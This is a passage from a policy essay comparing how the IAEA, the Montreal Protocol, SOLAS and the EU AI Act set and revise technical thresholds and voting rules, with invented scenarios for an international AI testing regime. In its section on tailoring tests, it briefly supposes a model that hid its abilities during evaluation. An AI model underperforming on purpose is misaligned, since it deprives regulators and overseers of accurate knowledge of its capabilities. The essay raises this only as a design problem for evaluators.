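The staff were bolder about how they used the number. Carlson explains that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 exposed the weakness of uniform inspections, which concentrated effort in the countries with the largest nuclear industries and gave too little attention to places where the risk of a secret programme was high. The model agreement already allowed the agency to take a country's circumstances into account, but the agency had hardly used that power.

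Under the agency's State-level concept, the staff plan inspections for a country as a whole. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, they first work out the plausible routes by which it could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. One route might be to divert spent fuel from a declared reactor, extract the plutonium secretly at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The staff then set an objective for detecting activity along each route, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time. Finally, they choose inspections and other checks to meet these objectives and put them into a yearly plan. The approach and the plan are internal documents, although the agency consults the country, particularly about work on its territory.

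The IAEA first applied a state-level approach in 2001. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the agency presented the general framework to the Board in 2002, the Board took note of it, and the secretariat went ahead. At first the agency used the method only in countries with an Additional Protocol where it had already concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use (the "broader conclusion"). Because it had few doubts about these countries, it could inspect some of their facilities less. In 2011 it began to develop approaches for other countries, where an individual assessment might lead to more inspections.

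### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

In September 2012 the General Conference asked the secretariat to explain the concept to the Board. The Director General did so in August 2013 in report GOV/2013/38. At the Board's September meetings, several governments raised enough questions that he promised a second report. The secretariat then invited written comments and held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. The second report was GOV/2014/41, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

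The document refers to the critics only as "a number of Member States". Russia was the most prominent. Its diplomats objected to the secretariat developing the concept without the Board's approval, and feared that the concept would let political judgements and information from foreign intelligence services influence how the agency treated a country.

The Director General answered with a long list of assurances. The concept would give neither the agency nor any state new rights or duties, and would not change how the agency interpreted existing ones. Staff would analyse what a country was technically able to do without judging what it intended. When they adapted inspections, they would consider only six factors:

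- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's existing conclusion about the country
- its nuclear industry and related technical abilities
- the quality of its own system for keeping track of nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use certain methods there, such as inspections at short notice
- its cooperation with the agency
- the agency's past experience of working there

He also promised that checking declared nuclear material on site would remain the core of the system, and that the aim was not to shift inspections from one group of countries to another.

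These promises limited the staff's discretion without removing it. The list of factors is closed, so an inspector could not openly cite a government's alliances or its votes at the UN. But two officials could disagree on whether the same late report showed poor cooperation or an overworked ministry. The agency also kept the right to use information from third parties, which would include intelligence, and promised only to review and validate it. A government that distrusts the source may not trust the agency's check.

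The secretariat asked the Board only to "take note" of the clarifications and of the Director General's intention to keep it informed. In a record from the United Nations General Assembly session that opened in September 2014, one delegation welcomed the Board's having done so. Taking note let the secretariat continue, while critics could still say they had never approved the concept. Governments kept arguing over the wording of the General Conference's safeguards resolution. Brazil proposed an extra paragraph based on the new document, according to a committee record from the IAEA (2014).

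The concept then spread quickly, and no country had to ratify anything. In August 2014 the agency was using individual approaches in 53 countries. By the end of 2018 it had developed them for 130, which held 97 per cent of all nuclear material in countries with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the concept as one of the main stages in the history of safeguards.

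### The case for leaving decisions to the staff

Supporters of giving a secretariat this much authority usually argue that it can act faster than governments, knows more than they do, can keep methods secret and will treat countries equally. The IAEA's record supports some of these arguments much more than others.

The State-level concept is good evidence that a secretariat can act quickly. The agency introduced its first approach for an individual state only four years after the Board had approved the Additional Protocol, and even the two-year dispute was shorter than many treaty amendments. But the staff have kept the same significant quantity since at least 1980, when the agency published its first glossary, even though they had the power to change it quickly. A secretariat can avoid the delay of ratification, but it may still wait for governments to agree even when no rule requires it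 to.

The agency had enough expertise in both cases. According to Kyd, it knew in 1994 that less than 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so better knowledge of physics would not have changed the 8 kg threshold. Expert judgement mattered more for the State-level concept, because counting declared material cannot show whether a hidden plant exists. Carlson accepts that conclusions based on judgement can never be as definite as those based on counting. He thinks states will trust them only if they understand what the staff look for and believe the staff apply the same standards consistently. Experts therefore have to explain more to non-experts as decisions depend more on judgement.

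A plant manager who knows when inspectors will come and which containers they will open can move material beforehand, which is a reason to keep inspection plans confidential. That reason does not apply to the significant quantity, which the agency has published for decades. Cochran and Paine could criticise the number because it was public, but SAGSI's reports were confidential, so they could not see how it had weighed cost against safety. Publishing that reasoning seems unlikely to have helped anyone steal plutonium. In the State-level dispute, the secretariat likewise described its method at length while keeping the approach for each country internal.

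Equal treatment is the most difficult claim to judge, because the two episodes involve different kinds of equality. Under the significant quantity, every country faces the same number, even though 8 kg of plutonium may be a generous allowance for an advanced country and a reasonable one for a beginner. Under the State-level concept, countries go through the same procedure but may end up with different inspections. This fits the risks better, but governments have to take more on trust because they can't confirm equal treatment by comparing the number of inspections. A country inspected twice as often as its neighbour needs to know why, and the full answer may involve confidential details about the neighbour.

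The agency also promises consistent treatment only among countries with the same type of agreement. Its conclusions for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States cover only nuclear material in selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements limited to particular items. Governments wrote this inequality into the agreements, so no secretariat could correct it by being impartial.

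### What keeps a secretariat in check

Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference, and the Director General works under the Board's control. A Director General who wants another term has a reason not to surprise the governments that will vote on it. This check works best before a decision, when staff drop an idea they expect to cause trouble, so outsiders rarely see it.

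Governments also approve the budget. This gives them strong but imprecise control, because cutting money for inspections affects good inspections as well as those a government dislikes. The budget discouraged a stricter rule for the significant quantity. A tight budget can therefore keep officials from doing something they have good reason to do, even though governments often worry about officials exceeding their powers.

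Every year the Director General reports to the Board on how inspections went. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), the secretariat asked the Board to take note of the report, as it had for the State-level concept. In the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the secretariat disclosed that it could no longer draw the broader conclusion for one country, though the summary did not name it. The full reports are restricted, so governments learn much more from them than the public does.

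SAGSI's outside review improves the staff's decisions, but the group is a weaker check than its membership suggests because it cannot hold the staff to account. Its experts can tell the Director General that a figure is wrong, but he chooses them, approves their agenda and receives their reports in confidence. If he rejects their advice, the Board may never find out.

The Board can ask questions, demand a report and instruct the Director General. Under the Statute, it also decides what to do if a country may have broken its agreement, so a finding by the staff does not automatically lead to a penalty. A single government cannot formally stop the staff from changing a method, which gives it much less power than it would have under draft AI treaties that would let one state veto a technical body. It can still make the change slow and tiring, as critics of the State-level concept did, and it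 can refuse to cooperate beyond what its agreement requires.

### If staff set the threshold for AI

Suppose the twenty states' treaty required safeguards only for models with "significant" cyber capability and let the secretariat define "significant", which it set at taking over six networks out of twenty. If new evidence showed that models able to take over three were already helping criminals shut down hospitals, the director-general could lower the threshold to three within a week.

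But if eight models a year reach six networks and twenty reach three, lowering the threshold from six to three would require the secretariat to review two and a half times as many sets of safeguards. It would need more staff and computing power. The two host states would probably pay for most of this, and their companies would face more delays. The director-general might reasonably wait for the next budget to lower the threshold, and then postpone it again. To make such a delay visible, the treaty could require the staff to publish each year the lowest score at which they have evidence of serious harm, next to the threshold they use. If the two numbers differed, governments would have to defend the gap as a choice about cost and risk, and the staff could not present it as a technical finding.

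Tailoring tests to each developer would cause a different quarrel. The secretariat might normally allow a model ten attempts at each network, but allow thirty if the developer's previous model had hidden its abilities. For a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, that would raise the chance of taking a given network from about 40 to 79 per cent. The staff would have a sound reason for the extra attempts, but if the developer were Chinese and most of the others American, Beijing would see a Chinese company facing a harder test than its competitors.

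The treaty could limit the permitted reasons to a closed list, as the IAEA did with its six factors, and let the developer see which one the staff used. That would rule out openly political reasons, but the two governments could still disagree about whether the earlier model had hidden anything. The secretariat could avoid that argument by giving every model thirty attempts, which would take three times as much computing.

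## Majority and weighted voting in the Montreal Protocol and SOLAS

Governments can outvote a dissenter on a technical list at both the IAEA and the OPCW, but they have hardly ever changed such a list. The parties to two other treaties have changed their technical rules many times. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer, and two thirds of its parties can tighten the limits for everyone. Under SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, a new rule takes effect unless a large bloc of governments objects, and a government that objects alone exempts only itself.

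### Adjustments and amendments

The Protocol's annexes list the controlled substances, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and the halons in fire extinguishers. Its articles set how quickly the parties must cut them. The parties can make deeper or faster cuts in a listed substance by adopting an adjustment, which binds all of them without ratification. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

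Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its current version, sets out how an adjustment works:

1. The parties base it on the treaty's regular assessments by expert panels.
2. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
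4. If they fail, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it as a last resort. The votes in favour must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.
5. It binds every party six months after the treaty's depositary, which keeps the official text, notifies them, unless the decision sets another date.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments on 7 December 1995 that took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the copy kept by the University of Oregon. The adjustments took effect eight months after adoption, or about fourteen months after the start of the notice period before the meeting.

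Article 2(9) does not specify who may propose an adjustment. In March 1990, Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), drew up revised proposals after informal talks with twenty countries, according to UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. The OPCW's Director-General could not do the same in 2018 and had to wait for a member state to propose the novichok entries.

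The parties can also adjust the figures used to compare one gas with another. Each gas has an ozone-depleting potential, and a party multiplies its tonnes by that number to find its "calculated level". Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of a gas with a potential of 1 in the base year and must now stay below 75. If it now uses 40 tonnes of that gas and 40 tonnes of a second gas in the same group with a potential of 0.5, its calculated level is 60. If the parties doubled the second gas's potential to 1, the country's level would rise to 80, over its limit, even though it used no more gas. Changing the scoring rule in an AI test can likewise push a model over a threshold when the model itself hasn't changed. The Montreal Protocol leaves such changes to the parties, whereas many regimes would probably leave them to staff.

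The parties used both routes in London in June 1990. They replaced a planned halving of the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 by adjustment, and added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and further CFCs by amendment. Gallagher (Houston Journal of International Law, 1991) reports that negotiators had learned of "designer substances", variants of the controlled CFCs that the treaty did not cover. The OPCW would later face the same problem with novichoks. The London amendment needed at least 20 ratifications to take effect, fewer than the usual two thirds of the parties. The EEC Council's *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* had to approve only the amendment, because the adjustments already bound the European Community.

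### From consumption to a double majority

Under the 1987 protocol, an adjustment also needed two thirds of the parties present and voting, but those parties had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), the text of the London amendment, replaced the consumption requirement with the two separate majorities.

In a hypothetical case with sixty parties, forty of them developing countries, the four largest consumers account for 55 per cent of all consumption. Under the 1987 rule, those four could block a cut that the other 56 wanted, because the 56 would represent only 45 per cent. Under the London rule, the four could not block it alone, so the biggest consumers lost the most from the change. If everybody votes, opponents need 21 votes overall, or half of either group, which means 20 developing countries or ten of the others.

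They probably accepted it because the treaty needed more members. Tolba told the London meeting that the treaty's sixty parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption, but that a hundred UN members had yet to join, including two with more than a third of the world's people, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The two were presumably China and India, which attended as non-parties. If they built their refrigeration industries on CFCs, they could undo much of what the parties achieved. Under the old rule, their votes would have carried little weight because they still consumed little.

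Gallagher says that the new voting rule reflected greater concern for developing countries with low consumption. The London package also created a fund for them of $160 million over three years, which could grow to $240 million if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in June 1991, though nobody can say how much of that decision was due to the voting rule and how much to the money. The parties also applied the double majority to decisions about the fund. A Malaysian delegate later praised the fund's "equal voting rights for North and South" and said that developing countries trusted it, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*.

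Weighting votes by current consumption would also have given the countries still using CFCs control over any further cuts. The parties eventually set a date of 1996 for ending CFC consumption in industrial countries, while most developing countries had until 2010. The countries that finished early would have lost nearly all their voting weight on CFCs.

The original 1987 *Montreal Protocol* also used consumption to protect one planned cut from cancellation. It scheduled a halving of the main CFCs that would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A deadlock would therefore have let the stricter limit take effect. An AI treaty could likewise schedule a lower capability threshold for a fixed date, so that a host state could not keep the old one by prolonging the talks. However, the drafters would have to choose the lower threshold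 before knowing what models could do by then, and a large majority would have to agree to correct a bad guess.

### Many adjustments and hardly a vote

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Only two of the seven came after 1999, but the parties have still used their quick procedure far more often than the members of the OPCW or the IAEA have used theirs.

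Expert panels helped by giving each meeting an agreed starting point. The parties set up panels on science, environment, technology and economics, and committed to reviewing the treaty's controls periodically in light of their findings. More than 500 scientists and other experts contributed to the work behind the report on which the London negotiations were based, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). By then the parties knew that the 1987 limits would not stop the damage, even if every country in the world complied. This made it hard for a government to claim that there was no reason to discuss cuts, though it could still dispute their size.

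The panels have no vote, and their findings did not settle every argument. In March 1990 one delegation objected that others were rushing to add substances that nobody had studied adequately. Several delegations replied only that the proposals had met the six-month notice rule.

Industry also made agreement easier. In London, many developed countries reported they were already ahead of the treaty's timetable, and some said deadlines had encouraged their companies to look for substitutes. An adjustment mostly required other countries to do what these governments were already doing. Frontier AI developers have no comparable substitute to sell when a test holds back a model, so an AI panel could produce equally good evidence and still meet more resistance.

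The parties seem to have done nearly all of this without voting. A single news article, in Sentient Media, reports that they did not vote on anything until 2016. If it is correct, the first six rounds of adjustments passed by consensus. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer quoted in the article, thinks consensus works only because states know a vote could follow. The novichok case supports her, since Russia joined a consensus when the other states could probably have outvoted it. The ozone record is also consistent with her view, but governments that agreed with the science and had substitutes available might have reached consensus under almost any rule.

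Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-Making and Treaty Evolution*, gives a broader reason why governments accept such procedures. Environmental problems change as economies and technology do, so negotiators can't write rules in advance for every case. They do better with what economists call an incomplete contract, which deliberately leaves some matters to be decided later. A government that signs one gives up some control over those decisions, but so do the others, and it avoids being stuck with a rule that no longer works.

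### Where the quick route ends

Companies had replaced many ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, so the parties could not restrict them through an adjustment, however large the majority. They had to negotiate an amendment, which took seven years, according to Climate Home News. They adopted it by consensus in Kigali on 15 October 2016, after nearly 24 hours of final negotiations. IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs* reports "moments of near collapse" in the talks. The package included different timetables, exemptions for very hot countries and help for developing countries.

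The parties could have put an amendment to a vote as a last resort, but they would have gained little because a country that lost could decline to ratify it. Adjustments, by contrast, bind even the countries that vote against them. The threat of a vote is therefore much weaker for amendments, and negotiators have to offer reluctant countries something they want. Ratification did not cause much delay. By the time the parties met again in 2017, enough governments had ratified the Kigali Amendment for it to take effect, according to IISD.

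The amendment also extended the quick route to HFCs, which now have their own annex. Article 2(9) applies to the controlled substances in that annex. A state that ratified the Kigali Amendment therefore accepted the HFC timetable and agreed in advance that later majorities could speed it up.

In the invented regime of twenty states, the same division would let the conference lower the cyber threshold from six networks to four by adjustment, while a new test for biological weapons would need ratification. Governments could reasonably want this, because a new area of testing might expose different companies and secrets. But it would also make the regime slowest to respond to new dangers. Negotiators could reduce the delay by listing several risks at the start, including biological weapons, and letting the conference add some of the tests later by adjustment. They would probably have to describe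 the risks quite precisely before governments agreed to that.

### Silence and objection under SOLAS

Governments adopted the first SOLAS convention in 1914, after the *Titanic* disaster. The fifth, from 1974, introduced tacit acceptance, and governments have since amended that convention many times, according to *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

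Any party may propose an amendment to SOLAS, which IMO circulates at least six months before debate. The Maritime Safety Committee, expanded so that every party can take part, adopts technical amendments by a two-thirds majority. Article VIII then gives governments two years to object, and those that don't are treated as having accepted the amendment. The committee can set a different period of at least one year by a two-thirds majority, according to the text on i-law.

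Objections stop the amendment for everyone only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951), which reproduces the convention, contains both conditions. Gross tonnage measures a ship's size, so a few countries with very large fleets can meet the second condition without meeting the first.

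If the objections don't reach the threshold for blocking an amendment, it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, except for governments that objected and haven't withdrawn their objections. One government's objection therefore can't delay the amendment for others, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90-day silence rule, one objection delays the change for every member. SOLAS also lets a government accept an amendment but delay applying it for up to a year, or longer if the committee allows.

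Governments had until 1 July 2015 to object to a set of changes to the code for life-saving equipment, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2016, according to a treaty document published by the UK government (2020). With the shortest permitted objection period, a new rule takes effect eighteen months after governments receive the adopted text, and at least two years after it is proposed. That is slower than an ozone adjustment, although SOLAS has the more permissive rule for governments that object.

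Amendments to the SOLAS articles and the first chapter of its annex, which contains general provisions, follow a stricter procedure and bind only the governments that accept them.

The four questions have these answers for the two treaties:

| | Ozone adjustment | Ozone amendment | SOLAS technical amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Not specified | Any party | Any party |
| Who approves | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority in both groups | Consensus or a vote, then ratification | Two thirds of the expanded committee, then silence |
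| What one objector can do | Force a vote | Decline to ratify | Exempt itself |
| Time | About 14 months in the 1995 example | Seven years of talks for Kigali, plus ratification | At least two years |

If the twenty states copied the SOLAS rule, any seven of them, or any group with half of all computing power, could block a new threshold. If the two host states each held 40 per cent of computing power, neither could block a threshold alone. One of them would need the support of smaller states with another 10 per cent, but the two together could block any threshold. When the conference voted to adopt a threshold, each host state would have only one vote, as countries with large fleets do in the IMO committee.

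### What a share of the votes is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by how often a member is critical, meaning that a coalition with enough votes to win would lose without that member. The index is the number of winning coalitions in which the member is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Suppose, for example, that a council of four members weights votes by computing power, giving A 45 votes, B 35, and C and D 10 each. If a decision needs 67 votes, there are four winning coalitions: A with B, A and B with C, A and B with D, and all four members. Each of them loses if A or B leaves, and none loses if C or D leaves. A and B are therefore critical four times each, so each has 50 per cent of the voting power. C and D have a fifth of the votes between them but no voting power, because their votes can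 never change the result.

If the council lowers the requirement to 60, A can also win with C and D, since 45, 10 and 10 make 65. A is now critical in all five winning coalitions and B in three. C and D are each critical once, in the coalition that wins without B. The shares of these ten cases become 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent.

| Votes needed | A (45 votes) | B (35) | C (10) | D (10) | Who has a veto |
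|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | A and B |
| 60 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | A |
| 51 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | Nobody |

With a simple majority of 51, B's 35 votes give it no more power than C's 10. B, C and D can each win with A, or all three can win together against A. A government negotiating over its weight should therefore give at least as much attention to the number of votes needed to win.

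The index gives A 50 per cent in all three rows, although A can block everything in two of them and can lose in the third. The index also treats every coalition as equally likely. If A and B are rivals that never vote together, a council that needs 67 votes can't decide anything. With 60 votes needed, A can still win, but only if both C and D agree. Each of them could then demand far more for its vote than an index of 10 per cent suggests.

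### Votes in proportion to computing power

The strongest case for weighting votes by computing power is that the governments of the main developers may refuse to join without it. The Montreal Protocol began with weighted votes, presumably in part to reassure large consumers. Its parties dropped them when they needed to attract countries with little consumption but a large future market. An AI regime would start with the opposite problem, because the countries it most needs already have the computing power.

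But weighting votes by computing power would give the most influence to the governments whose companies the regime is supposed to regulate. Those governments would have an interest in a high threshold, a small testing budget and a scoring rule that suits their companies' models. A government could also gain votes by building more data centres, which would give it a political reason to build them as well as a commercial one. If the regime slowed that building, states that complied would lose influence to those that didn't, just as states that cut their CFC consumption would have lost influence if votes were weighted by consumption.

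Measurement would also cause conflict, because a small change in voting shares can remove a veto. In the council that needs 67 votes, B has a veto with 35. If B's share falls to 33 and C and D rise to 11 each, A, C and D together have exactly 67 votes and can win without B. One large data centre, or an error of two percentage points in estimating everybody's chips, could be enough to cause this change. Governments would have a reason to exaggerate their computing power before a vote and hide it before an inspection.

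Even the ozone negotiators, who counted tonnes of chemicals, disagreed about such figures. In March 1990 one delegation rejected an estimate that developing countries consumed 200,000 tonnes, because it combined their imports with their production capacity rather than their actual production. Parties measuring computing power would likewise have to decide whether to count chips that a company owns but hasn't switched on. They would also have to agree how many older chips equal a new one, and whether an American company's data centre in another country counts for the United States or for the host. A ship counts for the country where it is registered, though its owner may be from another country.

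States could use computing power only to decide when the regime takes effect. The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* could take effect only after 25 states with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage between them had joined. A similar condition based on states' share of computing power would assure each host state that its companies would not face the tests while most of their competitors stayed outside. States would need to measure computing power only once, and the condition would not make the regime harder to update afterwards.

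The London double majority would be a less useful model if the developers' group had only two members, since each would have a veto. Both groups in the ozone treaty are large. An AI treaty could widen the developers' group to include, for example, every state with a very large data centre. If the group had seven members, four would form a majority and neither host could block a change alone. But the two hosts might refuse to join on those terms.

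A SOLAS-style rule that lets states with half of all computing power block a threshold seems the best compromise among these. At the 40 per cent shares assumed here, the two hosts could together block a threshold that both oppose, but neither could do so alone. The treaty would have to fix the shares for several years at a time, because otherwise a host that grew to 50 per cent would gain a veto that nobody had agreed to give it.

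### Opting out of a common threshold

An opt-out is easier to accept in ship safety than in AI testing. If one country rejects a new rule on lifeboats, passengers on ships registered elsewhere still get the better lifeboats. If one host state rejects the lower threshold of four networks, its company can release a model that takes five networks, and criminals can use it against a hospital in any of the other nineteen states. Companies in those states would then press their governments to opt out too.

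Opt-outs from a common list can also leave countries with different duties, even when no single opt-out seems serious. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental treaties, describes a treaty that added 20 substances. Australia had accepted none of them, India eight and China 11, all within the treaty's rules.

The Montreal Protocol uses trade restrictions to discourage countries from refusing its controls. Since the London amendment, a party that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance, and the other parties must stop trading it with that country. They can make an exception if a meeting of the parties finds that the country fully complies with the controls anyway and has submitted data to prove it.

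States in an AI regime could likewise close their markets to models that exceed a threshold the developer's government has rejected. This would matter to a company that earns much of its money abroad, because large customers such as banks and hospitals would probably comply. It would work less well against misuse, because a model is harder to stop at a border than a tank of CFCs. A criminal may reach the model through a foreign account, and anyone can copy it if the developer has published it.

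Opting out to apply stricter rules causes much less trouble than opting out to apply looser ones. The Montreal Protocol expressly lets parties take tougher measures than it requires, so the common rule is a minimum. If one of twenty states set a stricter threshold and held back models that took over three networks in testing, the other nineteen would be no less safe, although that state's companies might complain.

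The twenty states could also allow opt-outs from the consequences of a test but not from the test itself. Every model would face the same networks, number of attempts and scoring rule, and all governments would receive the result. A state that rejected the threshold of four networks could let its company sell a model that took five, but the other nineteen would know the result before the release. They could warn their hospitals, demand extra safeguards or keep the model out of their own markets. If the objecting state could also change the number of attempts or the scoring rule, the others could not be sure that a result of five networks meant the same thing there as in their own countries.

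## How the European Union can change its AI threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models used more than a set amount of computation in training. This threshold applies in all 27 member states, and none can opt out. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change it without ratification by any national parliament. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, can each block a change.

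### A presumption at 10^25 operations

Developers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication. The Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach it in about 29 days.

Article 51 classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities.

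A model in this class can still go on sale, but its developer must evaluate it, look for ways it could be misused, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out. The computation threshold therefore determines which developers must test for systemic risks, but not which test results count as dangerous.

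A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the threshold even if it is better at hacking than some models above it. The Commission can designate such a model individually if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which begin with the model's size, its training data, the computation used and the kinds of input and output it handles, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The European Commission also mentions results from capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. The annex does not assign weights to the criteria, so the Commission has much more discretion in designating a single model than in applying the threshold. It can also update the criteria by the same procedure it uses to change the threshold.

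### Three months to object

The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that alters limited parts of a law under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. Article 51(3) grants the power, and Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts named by each member state, who have no vote.
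2. The Commission adopts the act and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect in every member state. It can do so earlier if both declare that they will not object.
5. If either objects, the act fails.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the majorities. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority. Because it isn't voting on a Commission proposal, that means at least 72 per cent of the member states, or 20 of the 27, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

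If the Commission halved the threshold and 19 of the 27 governments objected, they would be one short of the number needed to block the change, and it would take effect unless Parliament stopped it. The same change would fail under almost any rule that required governments to vote for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90-day silence rule, any one of the 19 could send the matter to a conference of all members.

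A government on its own can argue its case through its expert and try to persuade others. It can also ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the act, for example because the Commission exceeded its powers, but the new threshold would normally apply while the judges considered the case.

Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's delegated power at any time, by the same majority that it needs for an objection. The Commission could therefore lose the power to set another threshold after pushing through an unpopular one, although changes already in force would remain. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

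A delegated act adopted on 1 March 2027 would normally take effect around 1 June, or around 1 September if the European Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. Article 97 sets no deadline for drafting the act.

The Commission could also use a delegated act to add further thresholds, and Article 51(3) lets it supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models. It could therefore add a test score alongside the computation threshold without a new law. Changing what developers of classified models must do generally requires the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council must both approve the text, whereas a delegated act takes effect if neither of them objects.

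### A number that has not moved

As of the start of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold or published a draft change. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Those amendments mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI and kept the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

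Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. This wording is firmer than that of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, under which the Board "may" amend the annexes. But the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for considering one. By contrast, the Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025).

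The Commission may also have had good reasons to wait. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models exceed 10^25, which is an argument for raising the threshold, while better training methods let developers build capable models below it, which is an argument for lowering it. The second problem is less urgent because the Commission can designate individual models that fall below the threshold.

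The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six outside studies on general-purpose models in October 2025. None binds the Commission. One of them, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), proposes regular review periods and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. The review periods would supply the missing date. The paper also calls for clearer rules on how certain a developer must be that a planned training run will cross the threshold, because developers commit chips and money before training begins.

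Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly. Models that do well on one general test tend to do well on others. A statistical method called principal components analysis uses this pattern to give each test a weight, and the weighted scores add up to a single number. For example, the method might give a weight of 0.3 each to a test of general knowledge and a test of advanced science, and 0.2 each to tests of mathematics and programming. A model that scored 80, 60, 70 and 90 on them would get 74.

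The enforcing authority would then choose a reference model, taking account of legal, policy and risk considerations. The model with 74 points would fall into the class if the reference model had 70 points, but not if the reference model had 75. This makes the choice of reference model as political as the choice of six networks in the invented regime.

A score like this would catch a capable model trained with little computation. But because it measures general ability, a model specialised in hacking could do poorly in science and stay below the threshold. Several of the suggested tests are also public, so it is hard to rule out that a model has trained on the questions.

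### Developers still set the danger levels

The Act requires the developer of a classified model to evaluate it, but sets no score at which the model counts as too dangerous. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills part of this gap. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, civil society and others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind its chapter on safety and security. He now sits on the scientific panel that advises the Commission, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

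The safety chapter lists risks that every signatory must consider, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. Each developer defines its own risk tiers by measurable capabilities, decides which tier would be unacceptable and chooses evaluations that match the state of the art. The experts decided which risks to test for, the first of the nine decisions, and left most of the others to the developers. A level from a developer's own framework, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, can presumably serve as a tier under the Code.

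*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission answers that the Code is voluntary and that companies can show in other ways that they comply.

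Signing the Code does not protect a company from an adverse finding. The law presumes that a developer complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, but not if it follows the Code. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard by October 2026. Test specifications for frontier models would be out of date long before this process produced them.

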